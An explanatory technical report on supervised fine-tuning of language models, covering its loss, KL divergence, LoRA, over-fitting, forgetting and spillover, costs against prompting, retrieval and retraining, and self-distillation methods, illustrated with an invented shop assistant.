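# Supervised fine-tuning as a cheap alternative to retraining, and how it over-fits and spreads

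## What supervised fine-tuning changes in a language model

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changes how a trained language model responds. Developers collect prompts, pair each one with the answer they want, and train the model a little further so that it tends to reproduce those answers. People can write the answers, though another model often does. Full retraining is more expensive because it means training again from the start, or from an early stage, on the whole dataset with the correction included. Few developers would do that to fix a small fault, so they usually try SFT first. However, the fine-tuned model may fit the examples too closely, lose abilities it had before, or show the new behaviour where nobody wanted it.

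### From text predictor to assistant

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) uses the example of a 32,000-token vocabulary, which gives 32,000 probabilities at every step. To generate text, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The scores depend on the text so far and on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights set how strongly the units of the network act on one another.

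The first and longest stage is pretraining, in which developers adjust the model's weights on an enormous body of text so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI: up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, then 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and general knowledge, then another 50 or 100 billion to let the models handle longer texts. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If that text is "What is the capital of France?", the model might well continue with a question about the capital of Germany, as the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning* chapter points out, since the text could plausibly continue as a list of quiz questions.

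Post-training is all the training that turns this text predictor into an assistant. For Olmo 3, it consisted of SFT, then preference tuning on pairs of better and worse answers, then reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model's own answers receive a reward or a penalty. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, developers often continue to fine-tune models already in use, which keeps them current without repeating pretraining.

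An assistant's input also has to show whose turn it is to speak. The chat template does this with a fixed layout that puts special marker tokens around each message and labels its role as system, user or assistant. The system message comes first and holds the developer's standing instructions, known as the system prompt. It might include today's date or an instruction to talk like a pirate. The template ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there until it produces an end marker. The whole conversation is therefore still a single string of tokens that the model continues. The RLHF Book explains that developers normally mask the prompt during SFT, so that only the answer tokens count toward the loss and the model isn't trained to write the user's questions.

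### The loss, worked for one token

Suppose a shop runs a chat assistant. When customers complain about late parcels, it recites the tracking status, and the shop would like an apology first. Staff put together 300 such complaints, each with an answer that begins "Sorry". (The case is invented, and so are its numbers.)

Training needs a single number to reduce, the loss. For a prompt x and an answer of T tokens y₁ to y_T, the SFT loss is

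$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The SFT loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to each token in the example answer, given the prompt and the earlier answer tokens, averaged over the answer. Some papers sum these values instead of averaging them. Pretraining uses the same loss, so SFT differs in the data and the masking.

Suppose the first token of one answer is "Sorry". If the model gives it a probability of 0.01, the loss on that token is −log 0.01, or 4.61. If the model already gives it 0.90, the loss is 0.11.

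The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's probability, p, minus its target, which is 1 for the token in the example and 0 for every other token in the vocabulary. Training moves the scores against this gradient, so it raises the score of "Sorry" in proportion to 1 − p, which is 0.99 in the first case and 0.10 in the second, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's own probability.

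With a vocabulary of just three tokens, one can follow a whole step. The table below applies the pull directly to the scores, once, at full strength. (Real training moves the weights, and the scores only as a result.)

| First token | Probability before | Change in score | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.01 | +0.99 | 0.04 |
| Your | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0.53 |
| The | 0.39 | −0.39 | 0.43 |

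The probability of "Sorry" has roughly quadrupled. The probability of "The" has also risen, because the step lowered the score of its main rival more than its own. *SRFT* (2025) describes the mechanism as raising the target token and lowering all the others in proportion to their current probability. This is strictly true of the scores, but true of the probabilities only in the long run. If "Sorry" had started at 0.90, the same step would have raised it to 0.91.

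Tokens to which the model gave a low probability p therefore drive the update. *ProFit* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extends this argument from the scores to the weights, proving that the size of the gradient on the weights is at least a constant times 1 − p. The proof assumes, not unreasonably, that small changes in the network's weights can move the scores in any direction. *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking* (2026) likewise reports that uncertain tokens dominate the updates when there are few training examples.

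*Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that easy tokens, such as syntax and stock phrases, are so much more frequent that they use up the training signal before the model learns the rare tokens that matter. Whether this happens depends on how predictable the easy tokens are. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, and the model gives five of them a probability of 0.01. If we count each token's pull on the model as one minus its probability, the pulls of these five add up to 4.95. If the other 95 tokens each have a probability of 0.99, their pulls add up to only 0.95, so the five surprising tokens have more influence. If the 95 each have a probability of 0.90, their pulls add up to 9.5 and they outweigh the five. This calculation ignores that pulls in different directions partly cancel. A brief fine-tune of an already fluent model is probably closer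 to the first case, at least when the answers are in a style the model already predicts well.

Liu and colleagues had a strong model, Gemini 3 Pro, sort the tokens of reference answers into essential reasoning and replaceable wording, then looked up the probability that a smaller model gave each token. The low-probability tokens were mostly replaceable wording. This is a problem for someone teaching a model mathematics, because fine-tuning pushes hardest on those tokens. It suits the shop, which wants to teach wording such as "Sorry". But even there, the gradient lowers the probability of "Apologies", which would serve the customer equally well, by the same rule it would apply to an insult.

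### How reinforcement learning differs

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, compared the losses used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) and found two differences. SFT uses answers from a fixed outside source, whereas in RL the model generates the answers during training. RL also multiplies each answer's term in the loss by its advantage, meaning its reward relative to other answers to the same prompt. A poor answer has a negative advantage, so training lowers its probability. SFT has no negative examples and only trains the model towards the answers in the dataset.

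RL can only reinforce what the model already sometimes writes. If the shop's assistant apologises once in a hundred replies, RL can reward those apologies, but if it apologises once in a million, there are almost none to reward. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which RL without good demonstrations to start from often stalled on hard tasks where SFT did well. SFT can train the model on the right answer however unlikely the model was to write it. But nothing keeps that answer close to what the model would have written before, and Shenfeld and colleagues trace much of SFT's tendency to erase old skills to this.

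### One set of weights for every prompt

The shop's 300 examples are all complaints about late parcels, but training adjusts the same weights that the model uses for opening hours, refunds and everything else. A change that makes "Sorry" more likely after a complaint will therefore generally change its probability after other prompts too.

And the loss can't object, because it contains no term for a prompt outside the dataset. Imagine two fine-tuned models. One apologises when a parcel is late. The other apologises to everybody. On the 300 training prompts both give "Sorry" a probability of 0.99, and the rest of their answers match as well. Their losses are identical, down to the last decimal. Whatever makes training arrive at one and not the other, it isn't the loss on these data. (It has to do with the starting weights and the path training takes through them, and researchers are still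 working out the theory.)

Lin and colleagues fine-tuned models on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, with prompts that always named the moves up, down, left and right. They also tested the models with instructions that renamed the moves, so that 1 meant up, 2 meant down and so on. Success on the renamed version rose briefly during training, then fell to nearly zero. To check whether the models had lost the ability to play, the researchers gave them the new instructions but scored their moves by the old words. Success on this test closely tracked performance on the original puzzle. The models could still play, but they kept answering "up" when the prompt asked for "1".

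This happened because the instruction was the same in every training example, so a model that ignored it had the same loss as one that read it. When the researchers named the moves with random words in each example and stated the mapping in the prompt, ignoring the instruction raised the loss, and the models did far better on unseen names. This is evidence against the common view that SFT can only memorise. It comes from two decision-making games, Sokoban and a card-arithmetic task, so it is weaker evidence about open-ended conversation.

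### KL divergence: how far the answers have moved

To talk about side effects one needs a measure of how much a model's output has changed. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL for short, which compares two probability distributions P and Q over the same outcomes:

$$KL(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

Suppose the probability that a model opens its reply to "Where is my parcel?" with an apology is 0.10 before fine-tuning and 0.50 afterwards. The probability that it doesn't falls from 0.90 to 0.50. With the old model as P, the KL divergence is 0.10 × log(0.10/0.50) + 0.90 × log(0.90/0.50), which is −0.16 + 0.53, or 0.37. A shift from 0.10 to 0.11 would have given about 0.0005, and no shift gives zero. With the new model as P, the first example gives 0.51. Because swapping the models changes the result, KL divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense, and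 anyone who reports it should say which model was P and which prompts they measured it on.

The SFT loss is a KL divergence. *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026) describes the target for each position as putting all the probability on the token in the example. With that target as P, the sum reduces to a single term, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. Plain SFT therefore minimises the divergence from the examples and has no term for the divergence from the old model. Developers who want to keep the model near its earlier behaviour can add a penalty for divergence from the old model.

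### LoRA: training a small addition

The other common way to restrain a fine-tune is to train fewer numbers. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix W₀ frozen and adds a product of two thin ones:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k. The developer chooses a small rank r, and the constant α scales the addition. B starts as all zeros, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before fine-tuning. After training, the developer can add the scaled product BA to W₀, so that the model runs no slower than the original.

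LoRA trains far fewer weights than full fine-tuning. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, which *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses, A and B together hold 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 0.39% as many. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, the attention part of each layer has four weight matrices. If all four are that size, LoRA trains about 262,000 numbers there instead of 67 million. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough in GPT-3, whose matrices were up to 12,288 wide.

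Even so small an addition can have a large or widespread effect, because the product BA multiplies whatever passes through the layer on every prompt. A low rank restricts what kind of change training can make, but it does not determine which prompts the change will affect. How much a low rank protects against widespread effects in practice has to be measured by experiment.

### Three ways the repair can fail

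In the shop example, the training loss has fallen and the assistant now apologises in response to all 300 complaints. Any of three things may still be wrong.

Over-fitting means that the model has fitted the training examples in ways that don't help on new examples of the same task, which here is replying to customers about late deliveries. For example, a customer might write "Still no sofa, it's been a week", which is unlike any of the shop's 300 training examples. The assistant may reply with only the tracking status, as it did before fine-tuning, or it may apologise for a delay of two days because that was the usual delay in the examples.

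Forgetting is a decline in abilities that the model had before fine-tuning and was meant to keep. For example, an assistant that could explain the warranty in Spanish might get the terms wrong afterwards. This can happen even when the new behaviour has not spread to other tasks. The effect can be uneven across similar tasks. When Liu and colleagues ran ordinary SFT on a 4-billion-parameter base model with 2,000 general examples, its score on hard mathematics problems rose from 57.7% to 74.8%, while its score on school-level word problems fell from 82.5% to 55.4%. Part of such a fall may come from a changed style of answering rather than lost arithmetic, but a user would notice either way.

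Over-application occurs when a learned behaviour appears outside its scope, the set of prompts where it is wanted. It is also called spillover, leakage or broad generalisation. For example, an assistant that has learned to apologise for late parcels might tell a customer who asks when the shop opens, "Sorry about the delay. We open at nine." The opening time is right and the assistant still handles late parcels without mistakes, so it hasn't lost any ability. The error would be more serious if the assistant told a customer whose parcel is due on Friday that it was already late, and offered compensation.

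Over-fitting, forgetting and over-application need different test prompts, and a good result on one set is not evidence about the others. The shop can test for over-fitting with new complaints about late parcels, and for forgetting by comparing the model's performance on old tasks before and after fine-tuning. To test for over-application, it has to send prompts that call for no apology and count the apologies. An assistant that apologises in response to 98 of 100 new late-delivery complaints has an in-scope rate of 98%, but its off-scope rate could be 2% or 60%.

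That last count also depends on whether "Where is my order?", sent on the morning the parcel is due, is a complaint about lateness. The 300 examples don't settle this, and only the shop can decide it. Someone has to write the scope down before anyone can say that the model has gone beyond it.

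## What fine-tuning costs beside prompting and retraining

"Retraining" can mean starting over from pretraining, or keeping the base model and repeating only post-training, with corrected answers in place of the faulty ones. The two differ greatly in cost. Faults in an assistant's manner often come from post-training, so repeating post-training is the fairer comparison for a repair like the shop's.

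### Counting the operations

A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic needed to train a language model at

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of weights, also called parameters, and D is the number of tokens the model processes, counting repeats. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model computes its prediction. Working out how each weight should change takes about four more operations.

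Suppose developers pretrain a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. At about 6 operations per parameter per token, this takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. If they then fine-tune it on 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each, including the prompt, and go through the set three times, they train on 15 million tokens and use about 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations, a millionth as many. The ratio depends only on the token counts, because the model is the same size in both cases.

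A data-centre chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish the fine-tune in half an hour. Pretraining would take the same chip 57 years, or a thousand such chips three weeks.

Repeating the SFT stage of post-training would take 9.6 × 10¹⁹ operations if it originally used a million examples of 1,000 tokens, seen twice. That is 133 times as many operations as the small fine-tune but 1/7,500 as many as pretraining, and it would take the chip 67 hours. Repeating any preference tuning and RL would add to this.

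The best-known published figures come from a 2022 paper by Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI on InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Pretraining the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. SFT took 4.9, or 0.13% as much, and the RL run took 60, or 1.6%. By the rule above, the SFT run processed roughly 400 million tokens, against 300 billion in pretraining, which accounts for the 740-fold difference in compute. Developers have since used far more compute for RL, so 1.6% is a poor guide to what it would take to repeat post-training on a current reasoning model.

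Zhou and colleagues showed in 2023 that 1,000 carefully chosen examples can be enough to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model, with no RL. Human judges rated the answers of their model, LIMA, as good as GPT-4's or better in 43% of comparisons. LIMA was weaker in long conversations, so the researchers added 30 example dialogues, and the share of excellent replies in their test conversations rose from 45.2% to 76.1%. To add the dialogues, they went back to the pretrained model and fine-tuned it on all 1,030 examples. With so few examples, this takes hardly more compute than training the finished model further. The original 1,000 examples did take manual work, since the researchers selected or wrote them by hand.

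### What the rule leaves out

Fine-tuning requires someone to produce the answers the model trains on. To get worked solutions to their puzzles, Lin and colleagues had a model write 16 candidates for each prompt and discarded the wrong ones. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating 16 candidates of 500 tokens for each of 10,000 prompts would take an 8-billion-parameter model about 1.28 × 10¹⁸ operations, nearly twice as many as the training.

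A developer who tries ten settings has to run fine-tuning ten times. Replay, the practice of mixing in answers that preserve the model's earlier behaviour, can double the number of tokens in each run. Together these raise the compute from 7.2 × 10¹⁷ operations to 1.44 × 10¹⁹. Evaluation adds more, but the total is still about 1/50,000 of the compute used for pretraining.

Human time doesn't shrink in the same way. A person who spends one minute on each of the 10,000 answers works 167 hours, which costs $5,000 at an assumed $30 an hour.

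Memory can also limit what a developer can train. Full-weight training with Adam, the usual method for turning gradients into weight changes, needs about 16 bytes per weight, because alongside each weight it stores the gradient, two running averages and a second, more precise copy of the weight. For 8 billion weights, that is 128 gigabytes, more than one 80-gigabyte chip holds. With LoRA, the frozen weights need only 2 bytes each, or 16 gigabytes in total. The rank-8 additions from the earlier LoRA example, repeated in each of 32 layers, add 8.4 million trainable weights, which need another 0.13 gigabytes. Both methods also need memory for intermediate results. LoRA saves perhaps a third of the arithmetic, a smaller share than it saves of memory, because every token still has to pass through the frozen weights.

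### Prices and availability in late 2026

OpenAI is leaving the fine-tuning market. OpenAI's *Flagship models* still lists fine-tuning at $25 per million training tokens for GPT-4.1 and $5 for GPT-4.1 mini, but only for existing users. Since 2 July 2026, OpenAI has refused new training jobs from organisations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting them from anyone. On 14 January 2027 it will shut down GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, along with every fine-tuned version of them.

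*OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) reported OpenAI's explanation that more advanced models have made fine-tuning less necessary. OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-4.1, GPT-6 Luna, is also cheaper, at $0.10 per million input tokens compared with $3.00 for a fine-tuned GPT-4.1. Microsoft, by contrast, extended training on two older OpenAI models for current customers, according to its blog post *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026).

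New customers can still fine-tune open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. The AI company Thinking Machines sells LoRA training on such models through its Tinker service. The table shows what the 15-million-token example would cost at November 2026 prices, taken from OpenAI and from Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing*.

| Model | Provider | Price per million training tokens | Cost of 15 million |
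|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking Machines | $0.44 | $6.60 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Thinking Machines | $4.10 | $61.55 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | OpenAI | $5.00 | $75 |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | $25.00 | $375 |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | Thinking Machines | $32.00 | $480 |

Qwen3-8B is close to the 8-billion-parameter model in the example. Ten trial runs with replay would cost $132 and the 16 candidates per prompt another $48, for a computing total of $180, compared with $5,000 for reading the answers. Developers with their own hardware might pay less. Huynh (2026) estimated in *Tinker Model Pricing* that Tinker costs two to four times as much as raw computing for small models, though he was writing for Beam, which sells cloud computing. Stanford RCpedia's *Fine-Tuning Open Source Models* (2025) recommends local training for sensitive data, which developers would have to send to a managed service, but warns that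 local training takes more setup.

For very small jobs the price per token hardly matters. If the shop's 300 examples have 200 tokens each, three passes make 180,000 tokens, and training Qwen3-8B on them costs eight cents. Together AI, another fine-tuning provider, has a $4 minimum for most models. It bills for the training tokens times the number of passes, plus the validation tokens times the number of evaluations (*Fine-Tuning Pricing*, 2025). After training, it charges by the minute for a dedicated server to run the tuned model until the customer shuts the server down. A quiet shop could easily spend more on a day of hosting than on the training.

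RL costs more, as Lin and colleagues also note. OpenAI's *Billing guide for the Reinforcement Fine Tuning API* lists a price of $100 per hour of training on o4-mini, a reasoning model that OpenAI has since scheduled for shutdown. At that rate, the $375 for the GPT-4.1 job would have paid for less than four hours.

### A line in the prompt

Before paying for fine-tuning, the shop should try adding a sentence to its system prompt, such as "If the customer's parcel is late, begin with an apology." The sentence takes effect immediately, and the shop can delete it just as quickly. It also makes clear that the apology is for late parcels, which 300 training examples about late parcels would not.

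A short prompt is hard to beat on price. OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens for untuned GPT-4.1, and $3 and $12 for the tuned version. If a typical request has 500 input tokens and 200 output tokens, the tuned model costs an extra $1,300 per million requests. Adding a 40-token instruction to the untuned model's prompt costs $80 per million requests, so if that instruction works, fine-tuning GPT-4.1 never pays for itself.

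The shop could next try putting example answers in the prompt. Twenty examples of 150 tokens add 3,000 tokens to each request, or $6,000 per million requests. The fine-tune would save $4,700 of that and recover its $375 training cost after about 80,000 requests. But providers charge less for the opening of a prompt if they have recently processed the same text. At OpenAI's cached price of $0.50 per million tokens, the examples cost $1,500 per million requests. The fine-tune then saves only $200 per million requests and needs nearly 1.9 million to break even, which the shop is unlikely to get before GPT-4.1 shuts down.

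This result depends heavily on the surcharge. In 2025, Google charged the same for using a tuned model as for using its base model, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Vertex AI*. Without a surcharge, the fine-tune saves the full cost of the examples on every request.

Spending more on prompting doesn't remove all its limits. An instruction mostly brings out what the model can already do. The model may also follow it in nine replies and miss it in the tenth, especially when it is one of forty instructions. Examples help with a tone or layout that is hard to describe, but the model can copy their accidental features. (The worked repair later in the report compares in-prompt examples with SFT on the same fault.) A prompt also only works where somebody includes it. The shop controls its own assistant, but a developer who publishes a model's weights can't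 make strangers use a particular system prompt, so any new behaviour that has to travel with the model must be in the weights.

### Retrieval for new facts

Some complaints are about missing facts. If the assistant lacks the information that the courier changed its delivery days last week, training it on more apologetic replies won't help. With retrieval, software searches a store of documents and inserts the relevant passages into the prompt, so the shop can correct an answer by editing a document. Facts that change by the hour, such as a parcel's location, can't sensibly be stored in the weights.

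OpenAI charges $2.50 per thousand calls to its file search tool and bills the retrieved text as ordinary tokens. For GPT-6 Luna, processing 2,000 retrieved tokens costs $0.0002, while the search costs $0.0025, over twelve times as much. Storage is free up to one gigabyte.

Retrieval fails when the search returns the wrong passage or the model misreads the right one. It also doesn't change the model's manner, so an assistant that was curt about late parcels will still be curt. Fine-tuning can teach the manner, but it is a risky way to add facts because training on unfamiliar ones can make a model invent more answers (see the section on over-fitting). The two work well together because SFT teaches the model how to use the passages and retrieval keeps them current.

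### When to stop patching

The shop fine-tunes again each time it finds another fault. Every patch changes the weights that earlier patches depended on, so the shop needs to replay the earlier examples and retest the earlier repairs. Suppose each patch has 10,000 examples of its own, which take 15 million tokens, and replays all the earlier patches' examples in full. The tenth patch then takes 150 million tokens. By the sixteenth, the running total is 2.04 billion, slightly more than the 2 billion tokens of the repeated SFT stage in the earlier example. If each patch adds one set of tests and every new patch requires running them all, the shop will also have run 136 sets of tests by then.

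A new post-training run can become the better choice well before that. It mixes all the corrections together from the start, so the latest one isn't especially likely to undo the others. It can also leave out the examples that caused the fault, whereas a patch has to counteract their effect. Training Qwen3-8B on 2 billion tokens costs $880 at Tinker's price, so compute is not a major obstacle for a small model with no RL stage.

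Access is a bigger obstacle to repeating post-training, which requires the base model and the original post-training data. A customer of a closed model has neither, and many open-weight releases come without the data, although Olmo 3's release includes it. For developers who lack either, the practical substitute is to train the original released model once on all the saved corrections, which at least removes the effects of patching in sequence.

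LoRA can put this off. The 8.4 million added weights take up about 17 megabytes at 2 bytes each, so the shop can store each patch separately and load the one it needs. But the shop then needs a way to choose the right patch for each customer's message, and a complaint about both a late parcel and a wrong refund may need two patches that nobody has tested together.

Providers eventually retire the models that developers have fine-tuned. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano for removal on 23 October 2026, and Thinking Machines retired Llama-3.1-8B, among others, in June. A patch works only with the weights it was trained on, so the developer has to start again on the replacement, but can reuse the examples and tests if they were kept. It makes sense to run the tests on the new model before training it, since some of the old faults may be gone,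 and then to train once on those that remain.

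## Producing the training answers

The shop has 300 complaints and needs a reply to each. Staff could write the replies, or a larger model could, or the assistant the shop wants to repair. The choice affects more than cost. Training raises the probability of every token in an answer, so the model learns the author's other habits along with the apology.

### Where answers come from

People wrote the answers for the first instruction-following models. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and used demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts. People can write things that no model yet can, but they are slow and expensive. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026) say in *Self-Generative Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* that this is why developers turned to model-written data. Human annotators still helped produce the training answers for DeepSeek's R1, a 2025 reasoning model, but part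 of their work was cleaning up an earlier model's drafts.

A developer can also take the answers from a stronger model, which is one form of distillation. In 2025, DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller models on about 800,000 answers it had produced with R1. Distillation can teach a small model to write things it would almost never have written by itself, but it also passes on the stronger model's style and mistakes.

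In rejection sampling, the model being fine-tuned writes several answers to each prompt, and the developer keeps those that pass a check. STaR, by Zelikman and colleagues (2022), used this method to teach a model to reason. The model wrote out its reasoning and a final answer, and the researchers kept the attempts that ended in the right answer. Where the model failed, they put the right answer in the prompt as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. They fine-tuned on everything that passed, then repeated the process. DeepSeek used rejection sampling in 2025 for about 600,000 of its 800,000 training answers.

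Rejection sampling depends on how well the check separates good answers from bad ones. A program can check the answer to a sum, but it can't easily judge an apology. In Wu and colleagues' comparison of methods, Self-Instruct filters answers by fixed rules, ReST uses a separate reward model, and Self-Rewarding uses the model's scores for its own answers. If a model tends to write flowery apologies and scores them highly, each round of Self-Rewarding will make them more common.

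Training answers can also come from a model revising its own drafts. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues (2022) gave a model prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. The model wrote an answer, then repeatedly criticised and rewrote it using principles drawn at random from a list of sixteen. The researchers then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers.

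In a related method, Self-Rewrite, the old model rephrases somebody else's reference answers before training. Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) tested it in *InstructReplay* on three small models and two collections of new technical facts. Plain SFT raised accuracy on the new facts by 15.2 percentage points but lowered scores on five general benchmarks by an average of 28.1 points. Self-Rewrite raised accuracy on the new facts by 12.7 points and lowered the benchmark scores by an average of 11.5.

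Context distillation starts from a prompt that already works. In 2021, Askell and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a prompt containing fourteen example conversations, then trained it to behave the same way without them. The shop could add its one-line apology instruction to the system prompt, collect the assistant's replies, and train on those conversations with the instruction removed. It can collect ordinary replies to other messages in the same run to use as contrast examples. The most active area of work building on this idea in 2026 is on-policy self-distillation, which gives the model a different helpful prompt for each question.

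### Why likely answers disturb a model less

As in the one-token example, each token's pull on the model is one minus its probability, so training on a likely answer should change the model less. Suppose a 40-token reply opens with "Sorry", which the model gives a probability of 0.01. If a staff member wrote the other 39 tokens, and the model gives them an average probability of 0.3, the pulls add up to 28.3. If the model wrote them, at an average of 0.9, the total is 4.9. "Sorry" contributes 0.99 in both cases, and the rest of the pull changes wording that nobody complained about.

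The pulls from the model's own wording also tend to cancel. When the developer samples a token from the model, a token with probability p is the one sampled with probability p, and training then pulls its score up by 1 − p. Otherwise training pulls its score down by p. The expected pull is

$$p(1-p) - (1-p)p = 0$$

Training a model on its own unfiltered samples teaches it nothing on average. To teach it something, the developer has to filter the samples, or generate them with an instruction and then remove that instruction before training.

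Suppose the assistant opens 4% of its replies with "Sorry", 1% with "Apologies" and the rest with neither. If the shop keeps only the apologetic replies, 80% of them open with "Sorry" and 20% with "Apologies". Shenfeld and colleagues prove in *RL's Razor* that this distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the old model of any that always passes the filter, with the new distribution as P. The divergence is −log 0.05, or 3.00. If a style guide required "Apologies" every time, the divergence would be −log 0.01, or 4.61.

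Their experiments connect this divergence with forgetting. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using dozens of settings for both SFT and RL, and tested it on six general benchmarks. RL improved performance on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere, while SFT produced similar gains but weakened old abilities.

To find out why, they trained a small network to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, so many answers were equally good. Forgetting tracked the KL divergence between the old and new networks, KL(old ‖ new), measured on the new task, with an R² of 0.96 (1 is perfect prediction). The size of the weight changes was a much weaker predictor, with an R² between 0.34 and 0.58. SFT on the correct labels closest to the old network's outputs caused even less forgetting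 than RL.

On the chemistry questions, the researchers removed RL's penalty for wrong answers, which made it equivalent to SFT on correct answers that the model had just written. This preserved old abilities about as well as full RL. An offline method that penalised wrong answers taken from another model caused about as much forgetting as ordinary SFT. This is good evidence that the source of the answers matters more than the algorithm. Shi and colleagues found something similar when they mixed general instructions into the training data to protect old abilities. The average loss was 3.1 points with the model's own answers and 7.5 with the dataset's.

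KL divergence predicts forgetting less reliably in language models than in the digit network. The fit in the Qwen experiments had an R² of 0.71, and *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.52, which corresponds to an R² of 0.27 for a straight-line fit. The paper did confirm that SFT on answers from an RL-trained model causes less forgetting. None of these experiments measured over-application, and the shop's assistant could still learn to apologise to everybody even if its training answers were in its own words.

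### The model as its own teacher

Rejection sampling discards most of what the model writes. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) describes self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), which uses every answer. The same model acts as both student and teacher. The student receives only the question and writes an answer. The teacher also receives a reference answer, and computes next-token probabilities at every point in the student's text. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

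On a tool-use task, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 42% of problems unaided and all of them with a reference answer in the prompt. With the answer in the prompt, its KL divergence from the original model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained by SFT. The researchers also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. The model trained with SDFT answered 89% of direct questions fully correctly, compared with 80% for the one trained with SFT. On questions that used the facts indirectly, the scores were 98% and 80%.

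SDFT needs a model that makes good use of examples. On chemistry questions, it did worse than SFT at 3 billion parameters, but beat it by four points at 7 billion and seven points at 14 billion. It also took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long, because the student writes an answer at every training step.

Gold-Conditioned Distillation, or GCD, avoids the writing. Zhu, An and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, keep the teacher but compare it with the student along the reference answer. For a prompt x and a reference answer y* of T tokens, the loss is

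$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} KL\big(\pi_T(\cdot \mid \phi(x, y^*), y^*_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y^*_{<t})\big)$$

averaged over the dataset. Here π_θ is the student's distribution over the next token and π_T the teacher's. The teacher's prompt, φ(x, y*), contains the question, the whole reference answer and a request to repeat it. Each training step treats the teacher as fixed, and after the step the teacher's weights move 1% of the way towards the student's.

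GCD partly avoids penalizing acceptable alternatives, such as "Apologies" where the reference has "Sorry". Its target for each token is the probability the teacher assigns, whereas plain SFT uses 1 for the reference token and 0 for every other token. If the teacher assigns 0.55 to "Sorry" and 0.30 to "Apologies", training stops raising the probability of "Sorry" once it reaches 0.55, and raises that of "Apologies" if it is below 0.30.

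Zhu and colleagues measured the probability of the reference token at positions where the teacher's prediction was uncertain. It averaged 0.10 before training, 0.94 after SFT and 0.86 after GCD, though the initial teacher gave it only 0.55. They attribute the overshoot to the teacher drifting along with the student. The table gives their tool-use results, with accuracy on the new task first and the average of five general benchmarks second.

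| Model | Before | SFT | SDFT | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 34.0 / 64.4 | 60.8 / 59.7 | 55.7 / 61.7 | 66.3 / 59.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 36.1 / 62.0 | 62.9 / 57.0 | 60.8 / 60.4 | 71.1 / 57.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 52.6 / 66.0 | 66.0 / 64.0 | 35.1 / 66.0 | 67.0 / 64.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 55.7 / 63.6 | 62.9 / 60.8 | 63.9 / 59.1 | 65.0 / 61.2 |

GCD beat SFT by one to eight points on the new task, but by less than one point on the general benchmarks. A model trained with GCD therefore learns better from reference answers, but keeps only slightly more of its general ability.

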